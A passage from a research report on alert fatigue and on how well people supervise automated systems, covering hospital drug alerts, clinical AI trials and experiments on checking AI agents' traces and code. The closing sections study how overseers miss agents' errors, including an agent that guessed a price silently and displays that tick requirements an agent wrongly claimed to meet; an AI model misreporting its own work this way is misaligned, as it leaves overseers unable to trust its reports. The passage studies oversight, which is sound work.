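The last two comparisons are probably rates per alert. If so, MedAware led to far fewer changes in total. Suppose the old rules produced 10,000 alerts and physicians changed 500 prescriptions (5%) in response. MedAware would produce about 100 alerts and lead to about 40 changes. Each alert would be a much better use of attention, but a hospital that switched could lose more than 90% of the corrections. Some of those corrections may have been trivial, and one change that prevents a fatal overdose could matter as much as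 hundreds of minor ones.

MedAware also finds problems that the existing software misses. In a study at two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of them to be clinically valid. It may therefore be more useful alongside the old rules than as a filter on them. In the example above, adding MedAware would raise alerts by 1% and corrections by up to 8%.

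Another approach is to predict which alerts physicians will override and hide those. But if tired physicians dismiss every warning about a dangerous interaction, the filter will learn to hide that warning. Masud and colleagues raise this concern, and add that a model trained at one hospital may not work well at another. Training the filter on expert reviews of patients' charts would be safer, but those reviews take far more staff time than collecting clicks.

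### Control rooms and web browsers

Industrial plants faced the same problem earlier. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. Plants' alarm management is now shaped by two guides, EEMUA 191 (from a British-based association of equipment users) and ISA-18.2 (from the International Society of Automation). Both recommend *rationalisation*, in which engineers work out what the operator should do when each alarm sounds, and remove any alarm that needs no response. EEMUA 191 treats an average of one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as too many.

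The rule would remove most of the Alabama hospital's allergy warnings about drugs the patient already takes safely. It is harder to apply to a warning that calls for action in one case out of fifty. Averages can also mislead. A plant can meet the target by fixing a few faulty sensors that set off alarms all day, much as Vanderbilt got most of its reduction from one alert. Its operators may still get more alarms than they can handle in an emergency, when dozens sound for good reason.

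Web browsers allow much larger experiments. Google's Chrome warns users when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. Felt and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested a new version with simpler text and a design that made the safe choice prominent. Nearly 30% more users chose safety, but the researchers failed in their other aim of making people understand the warning. The design steered users towards an answer, which saved them the effort of judging the risk. That works well if the answer is nearly always right, but it doesn't help users whose case is an exception.

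Chrome has also reduced interruptions from websites that ask to send notifications. Users granted only about 10% of these requests on desktop. In *Shhh...be quiet!*, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2021) tested a quieter prompt for users who usually refuse and for websites whose requests most people refuse. In an experiment with more than 40 million users, the prompt cut unnecessary actions by up to 30% and reduced the rate at which users granted permission by less than 5%. This is unusually good evidence that a redesign can save attention with little downside. But a missed notification rarely hurts anyone, and Google could use millions of earlier answers to learn which requests people didn't want. A hospital has far fewer cases to learn from, and its mistakes are more serious.

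### Why before-and-after studies flatter a redesign

Most hospital studies compare the period before a change with the period after it. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 89% of these before-and-after studies found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 62% of the randomised trials. The trials may have tested different kinds of alert, but before-and-after studies also have biases that randomisation removes.

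Before-and-after studies can mistake the effects of other changes for those of a redesign. Alerts about flu vaccines appear more often in autumn, so a redesign in December will seem to reduce them. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies in that review allowed for the season. Vanderbilt's first round began in March 2020, just as the pandemic was changing which patients came to hospital. McCoy and colleagues tried to correct for this using the alerts that nobody had modified. If those appeared 20% less often after the round, they credited the programme with only 80% of the fall in the modified alerts.

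That correction can't remove a second bias. Hospitals tend to redesign the alerts that have been causing the most trouble. Some of those alerts will have performed unusually badly for a few months and would probably have improved without a redesign.

In the Dutch trial, before any adjustment, patients under the new system received 26% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses than patients under the old arrangements. The reduction fell to 12% after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients.

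### Why so few studies measure harm

Changes in prescribing are only a step towards the health outcomes patients care about. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision aids in patient record software, 46 of which included a clinical measure. Only 15% of the trials that used alerts measured alert fatigue. Only six trials reported which other decision aids the hospital was using, so it is hard to know whether an alert that worked in a trial would work for a physician who already gets fifty others.

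Serious harm from drugs is rare, so trials must be very large to show whether better alerts reduce it. If 1% of patients suffer a serious reaction and better alerts would prevent a tenth of these, a trial needs nearly 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight studies with a total of 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed what physicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of harm, with a confidence interval from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase.

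These studies compared alerts with no alerts, so they don't show whether better alerts would help more. But they weaken the argument that hospitals must keep every alert for safety. If the benefit of a whole class of alerts is too small to detect among 43,000 patients, removing the least useful ones is unlikely to do much harm on average, though it could still hurt an occasional patient.

### Keeping alerts in order

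The benefits of a redesign can also fade as new drugs arrive, guidelines change and departments add alerts. Few studies measure this. The Bayview comparison ended after five months, and only three of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed reported any ongoing monitoring of the system's performance. Vanderbilt's informatics team reviews each of its custom alerts once or twice a year, so maintaining them is recurring work.

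Many hospitals seem to spend too little on maintaining their alerts. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* still complained of too many alerts and too many false ones. The study found that the people who govern alerts have different priorities from those who receive them, and it calls for more resources to maintain alerts and retire old ones. A manager who removes an alert may be blamed if a patient is harmed without it, while keeping it wastes a few seconds at a time across thousands of clinicians.

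## Clinical trials where AI advises and where it decides

Trials of newer AI systems in medicine often measure clinicians' time more directly than studies of rule-based alerts do. The systems tested include some that only advise and some that decide certain cases on their own.

### Draft replies to patients

In 2023, UC San Diego Health began using AI to draft physicians' replies to patient messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) covers 122 primary care physicians. The researchers randomly assigned the 52 who volunteered to get the drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 never got them. Physicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and nothing went to the patient until they sent it.

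The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% cut in answering time. Instead, reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41%), presumably because physicians now had a draft to read as well as a message. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be chance. Before the drafts arrived, physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing, so these changes meant about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of writing. Replies also became 17.9% longer.

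One exchange suggests why the drafts saved so little. A patient wrote that a painful knee had improved but that an elbow now hurt. The AI's draft included a sentence expressing pleasure about the knee and a suggestion to consider an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the sentence about the knee, which had required no medical judgement, and replaced the rest with an explanation that an X-ray would probably show little without an injury and that an examination should come first.

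Later studies have found much the same. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used a draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading and 74 seconds writing, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started with a blank reply. Total time was about the same (153 and 157 seconds), but clinicians who opened a draft and kept less than a tenth of it took 171 seconds. At face value, these figures mean that a useful draft saves 4 seconds and a useless one wastes 14, so nearly four in five drafts would have to be useful before the tool saved any time overall. However, the clinicians chose which drafts to use, and the differences in total time were too small to rule out chance.

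AI-drafted replies to patients have reduced clinicians' perceived burden more than the time they spend. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, but many felt less burdened. Some physicians in Tai-Seale's study liked having a compassionate starting point, while others found the tone "overly nice". Editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. That would reduce the attention that replying takes, though a clinic that pays by the hour would save no money.

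### Notes on a visit the physician attended

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, describes a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues in which 238 outpatient physicians used one of two scribes or worked as usual. Both scribes significantly reduced the workload physicians reported. The evidence on documentation time is much weaker. The meta-analysis estimates an average reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

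*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of outpatient clinicians reporting burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. But the study had no randomised control group, and novelty could explain some of the improvement over such a short period.

In simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the time without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. The visits were not significantly shorter. Clinicians may have spent the time they saved on the patient, which would be valuable but wouldn't let a clinic see more people.

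Advisory AI is probably better suited to scribing than to drafting replies. The physician was in the room, so she can check a note against her memory of what the patient said and what she decided. A draft reply arrives before she has thought about the question, so she has to work out the answer to check it.

### Radiologists with a second opinion from AI

Radiologists who get AI advice still have to look at the scan, so the advice saves time only if it lets them spend less time looking. In one mammography experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI support raised the share of cancers that radiologists caught from 83% to 86%, but reading took 149 seconds with AI, compared with 146 seconds without it.

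In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) tested how AI advice affected professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved accuracy, but the predictions did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists also took longer when they saw the predictions. The predictions tended to make them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

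When the radiologists combined the AI's assessment with their own, they gave it too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent evidence. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow and the AI flags pneumonia because of the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than a separate test would.

Agarwal and his co-authors then calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best policy sends nearly every case either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, because in the experiment the AI's advice took extra time without reliably improving accuracy.

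Agarwal and Moehring later worked with Alexander Wolitzky on a general method for dividing work between people and AI, and tested it on people checking facts online. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that people again gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its prediction. Almost all the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction added very little.

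Both results depend on how people responded to the advice, which may change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or stopped checking as carefully. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

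The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled in that study, while diagnostic speed stayed about the same. This doesn't show that each scan needed less attention, because the number can also rise when fewer radiologists share the work or each works more hours on it. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which findings are false.

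### Letting AI choose the number of readers

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish trial MASAI, AI decided which scans needed two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

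The software also advised radiologists by marking suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. This protects their independent judgement, but it also means the marks could add to the reading time and could hardly reduce it.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading:

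| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings per cancer found | 181 | 419 |

The last row follows from the others. AI support cut the number of readings by 44.2%, and the radiologists found more cancers with no significant increase in false alarms. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, about the same share of scans went to a meeting to settle difficult cases, 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without.

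Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. *Specificity*, the share of healthy women it cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

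MASAI is the best evidence in medicine that partial delegation can save expert labour safely. But it can't show how much of the success came from using AI to choose the number of readers and how much from the AI's marks on the scans, because every woman in the AI group got both. A programme could halve its readings without AI by dropping the second radiologist. AI seems to have made that saving safe for about nine scans in ten.

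Counting readings probably overstates the time saved, because the AI removes the easy ones. In a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The researchers simulated leaving the normal group, 56.7% of all scans, unread. If every reading took the median time for its group, this would save only about 41% of the reading time.

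By the same figures, keeping a person involved when the AI is confident takes roughly 16 seconds per reading. Radiologists may have been quick because of the label or because the scans were obviously normal. A radiologist who reads a thousand scans a week would spend about two and a half hours on the normal group. The time per patient is modest, but the total would matter to a programme short of radiologists.

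In 2026 the German company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Some European clinics will now be able to save the time radiologists spend reading clearly normal scans. A separate monitoring system sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, but somebody still has to respond when it reports a problem.

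### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any symptoms, so patients need regular checks. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested software that makes the diagnosis alone. The trial took place at an eye hospital in Bangladesh that had far more patients than its three retina specialists could see. An operator photographed each eligible patient's eyes. On 51 randomly chosen clinic days, patients whom the software cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, the software still ran, but every eligible patient saw a specialist.

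The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. The specialists themselves saw 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on the others). The whole gain came from the 331 patients, 67% of those eligible on AI days, who finished their visit with the software alone and so freed their places in the queue for other patients.

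The software still needed people to take the photographs, which took about 10 minutes per patient, or roughly 82 hours for the 494 participants on the AI days. On the ordinary days, the specialists averaged about 18 minutes per patient of any kind, so the 331 skipped visits would have taken them up to 99 hours. Total human time therefore fell only slightly, if at all. The benefit came from moving work from retina specialists to operators whom the manufacturer had trained remotely, which is very valuable for a hospital with three specialists and a long queue.

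The trial compared autonomous AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that an advisory version would have done worse. If a specialist had spent one minute looking at the photographs of each patient the software cleared, that would have taken five and a half hours and reduced the 40% gain by about one percentage point. The gain therefore came much more from skipping the full examination than from skipping human approval. One minute might not be enough for a careful check, but even three minutes per patient would have left most of the gain.

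Waiting for a result could matter more than the minute itself. The software gave its result within 60 seconds of the photographs. Abramoff and colleagues note that when a remote specialist reads the images, the result arrives after the patient has left, and only about 30% of patients complete their care. Patients who have to come back may not do so. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that immediate autonomous screening raised the completion rate to 100% in a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, Wolf, Channa and colleagues' *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). An advisory system would need a specialist on call to match that.

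In Bangladesh, the software caught 93.9% of the cases that human graders identified and correctly cleared 84% of the patients without disease. It would therefore miss about 6 in 100 people with disease that needs treatment or follow-up. As a precaution, researchers asked cleared patients to return after three months instead of the usual 12. The trial did not measure whether anyone lost sight because the software missed their disease. The paper's listed affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

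### Normal chest X-rays

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, so clearing them automatically could save radiologists a lot of reading, though how much depends heavily on who the patients are. In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, AI could identify half of the normal X-rays, but only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so the workload would fall by 15%. In a Danish hospital study, AI could have reported more than 20% of all X-rays while making fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing service, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

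Screening healthy people offers more scope for autonomous AI. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of which tested the AI on films as they arrived. In the one large live study, which Vasilev also led, the AI classified 54.8% of 575,549 films as normal. The reviewers count 290 of those as missed abnormalities, or about one in 1,100. They also report no false alarms, which would mean that 45% of a general population had abnormal films. But they put the usual share at between 1% and 20%, so they seem to have counted every film the AI held back as a true abnormality.

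A high rate of automation doesn't help if the AI clears sick people. In one study in the review, from India, AI sorted 99.8% of about a million films and missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Developers can set a stricter threshold, but radiologists would still have to read many of the normal films. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that when AI catches more than 99% of abnormal films, it correctly clears only 28% to 67% of the normal ones.

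In the United Kingdom, the current saving is zero, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign each report. Nash and colleagues explain that whoever writes a report must also consider what the image means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. AI given only the image can't make that decision, so another clinician would have to.

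Nash and colleagues also list work that autonomous AI would leave or create. Radiologists would need to check a random sample of the cleared films, because otherwise nobody would notice if the AI got worse. Hospitals would need a way to handle patients who refuse automated decisions, and trainees would need sets of normal films to learn from. Radiologists might also tire faster if every remaining film was difficult. In Bangladesh, the eligible patients who still saw a specialist on AI days had more severe disease on average, yet the specialists kept up their pace. But these patients were only a minority of those the specialists saw, so the result is weak reassurance about fatigue.

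### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians were still reviewing the AI's work, so the pilot has not yet produced results on autonomy, and these figures measure agreement rather than time saved. The sample was also small, and the state has started an independent review.

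If the AI had sent every renewal it recommended, about 72 of every 100 cases would have needed no physician. A reviewing physician would have disagreed with the AI in six or seven of those. Some disagreements may have been about harmless details, but 91% agreement is well short of the 98% that Utah initially requires of Legion Health. In the later count, the AI completed only about one request in four, so the share of cases needing no physician could be much smaller than 72% in practice.

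The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements for the pilot and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. Utah also agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped, Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

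### Comparing the savings

| Task | What AI does | Effect on clinicians' time | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | Drafts | Reading up 22%, writing down 6% (not significant) | Read, decide, edit and send |
| Clinical notes (simulation) | Drafts | Documentation down from 36% to 11% of the visit; visit not significantly shorter | Check and correct the note |
| Mammograms, marks only | Advises | 149 seconds instead of 146 | Read every scan |
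| Mammograms, MASAI | Chooses one or two readers | 44% fewer readings | At least one radiologist reads every scan |
| Diabetic eye checks | Clears patients | 40% more visits per specialist hour | Photograph everyone, examine those not cleared |
| Normal chest X-rays | Clears films | 15% to 55% fewer films to read, mostly estimated | Read the rest, audit a sample |
| Prescription renewals | Recommends, later decides | Not yet measured | Physician review in the first phase |

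The savings are clearly larger where AI decides, but those tasks are also unusually easy to hand over. In an eye check, the software looks for one disease, which most patients don't have, and anyone whose result is unclear can see a specialist the same day. Patients' messages, by contrast, can be about anything. An autonomous system would save nearly all the time a physician spends on a reply, but it would also have sent the advice about the elbow X-ray that the physician deleted.

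The trials also differ in what they measured and where they started. A 44% cut in readings does not necessarily cut reading time by 44%, and MASAI started from a system in which two experts read each scan, so there was an obvious reading to remove. The eye clinic had enough patients waiting to fill every free place. A clinic with fixed appointments might have sent its specialists home early instead, with no increase in visits per day.

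The number of cases an autonomous system can clear also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If missing a lung cancer is much worse than an unnecessary reading, a hospital will choose a strict threshold and save little reading time. The same software could save far more when screening visa applicants, where a looser threshold may be acceptable. Part of the difference in time saved between advice and autonomy therefore reflects how much risk people will accept, not how much attention the advice needs.

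Legal duties also affect how much time people spend supervising AI. A British radiologist has to sign a report on a normal film even if the AI is more accurate, so some of the supervision time is required by law and would remain under any interface. Utah, by contrast, removed a duty for one company. If a hospital had to pay for every harm its autonomous software caused, it might keep a physician supervising the software even if removing the physician would save a lot of time.

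None of these trials compared the same AI advising one group of clinicians and deciding for another. The closest evidence comes from the German mammography study and the calculation for the eye clinic. In both, a quick human check of each case the AI had cleared would take seconds or a few minutes. Neither shows how many of the AI's mistakes that check would catch.

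## Experiments on checking the work of AI agents

A radiologist checking an AI system's reading can look at the same scan, but someone checking an AI agent's answer may first have to work out what the agent did, which might include visiting twenty websites or editing ten files. Many agents therefore keep a *trace*, a record of their steps that can include plans, explanations and screenshots. Researchers have begun to test whether better ways of displaying traces make checking faster or more accurate.

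### What a long trace hid

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and runs code while the user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. The system's trace lists each action the agent takes, with summaries and screenshots.

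In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent's final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, and in five of ten attempts to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and the agent got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

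The aquarium errors were small and easy to overlook. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

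Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked odd. But a shorter trace would not have prevented every lapse. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway. It was also unclear which ticket price the user wanted the agent to use, because prices varied by day. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices.

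### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. The *flowchart* showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The *citation* display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to the relevant screenshots. The *specification* display listed requirements that a correct answer had to meet, followed by assumptions the agent had made where the request was vague. Participants could always see the full trace too.

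| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification display did best, but people spent about a third longer on it than on the others. The display may have made them check more without making each check easier. Each display also had its own three tasks, so some of the differences could come from the tasks.

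When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this mistake, because a plan to visit the aquarium's website, find the prices and multiply by four looks sensible even when one of the prices is a guess.

### Requirements and assumptions

The final interface linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant highlighted text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

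When participants correctly found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. The researchers reported this difference as a *Hedges' g* of −0.65, which is negative because the time fell. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard deviation here was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after the correction. Across all answers, the average time fell much less, from 233 seconds to 221 (g = −0.29).

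Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. The averages they report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old interface.

People who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

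Twelve people are too few to show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for g runs from −0.52, a medium-sized loss, to 0.94, a large gain. If every judgement were independent, the share of errors caught would have to rise from 54% to almost 90% for an experiment with 24 wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The experiment's conditions could also have hidden a benefit. Several participants found the interface hard to learn in a one-hour session. Participants were free to use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would hide any difference between interfaces. Some said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life. On the other hand, a real product would need software to write the requirements and highlights, and it would make mistakes that the researchers may have avoided.

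### Finding facts and judging answers

A better display can save much more time when people only have to look something up. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about the traces of agents that had trained an image classifier or improved the instructions for a medical question-answering system. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 seconds with an existing one. They also answered more accurately (93% against 80%) and found the work less demanding.

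The questions were about things like how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. The answers were all in the log, and the quiz showed participants where to look. Checking the aquarium answer is harder. Someone might find within seconds which page a ticket price came from, but she still has to decide whether it is the right price for this family. She may also need to notice something missing from the log, such as a page the agent never opened.

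People supervising an agent still need to be able to see its work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many faults in the code could produce the same visible problem and the feedback could not identify which one to fix.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) came closer to testing judgement. It tested a visual display of coding agents' traces on 20 people who had used such agents. They answered questions about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why, using extracts from ten real coding sessions. They took an average of 44 seconds with the new display and 99.7 seconds with the agent's ordinary log, and their answers were more accurate with the display. This is encouraging, but finding an error when somebody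 has asked about one is easier than noticing it in a finished job that looks fine.

Other evaluations are weaker. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that five people answered 84% of questions correctly with a graph of the agent's steps, but all five had used the older viewer first, so practice may have helped them. *Atlas* (2026) had participants rate, for example, whether they could tell why an agent made its choices. Ratings like these can reveal a confusing display, but they can't replace a count of the errors people catch. In Grunde-McLaughlin's final study, the new interface raised confidence most among people who had missed an error.

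A better display could probably bring out a lot of evidence that now goes unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. A display that put the conflicting evidence side by side could therefore spare a person from reading most of the trace. However, an AI model did the analysis, and it had the information that each run had failed. A tool that also had to check successful runs might raise many false alarms.

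Another AI system could also do part of the checking. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had an AI "manager" compare an agent's files with the agent's instructions and send it back to finish the job. After one audit, the completion rate of one small model rose from 44% to 78%. But the researchers scored only whether the required files were present, which is among the easiest things to check.

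### Code that passed its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee an agent when nothing looks wrong. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic tests did not detect in two, and failed the tests in the other two, where a comment explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

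Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% by task. In the easiest task, the code totaled members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total was not zero. In the hardest task, the code merged back-to-back classes in the same room into one.

The study gives no comparable rate for visible failures, because participants had to pass the tests before they could hand over the code. A failed test saved them two kinds of effort. They didn't have to decide whether the code deserved a closer look, and the comment told them where to start. With a silent defect they had to do both themselves, and most got stuck at an early stage:

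| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested for any specific problem. A clearer log of what the agent did would probably not have helped them much, but a list of the requirements the tests had not covered might have. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest building such a list but did not test it.

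Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to the repair itself, but catching a silent defect clearly took time too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than others.

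A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of the 24 tasks where it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 where a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before their first visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

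Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had really performed, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the increase. Participants made additional checks about as often as before, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it.

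These rates may not apply to ordinary programming. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which should have kept people alert, but nothing depended on the code. One participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. Developers who know their own software would also know better where to look for defects.

### When checking is worth the effort

That participant's remark suggests that people may skip checks because they don't think checking is worth the time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers) only if it makes checking easier.

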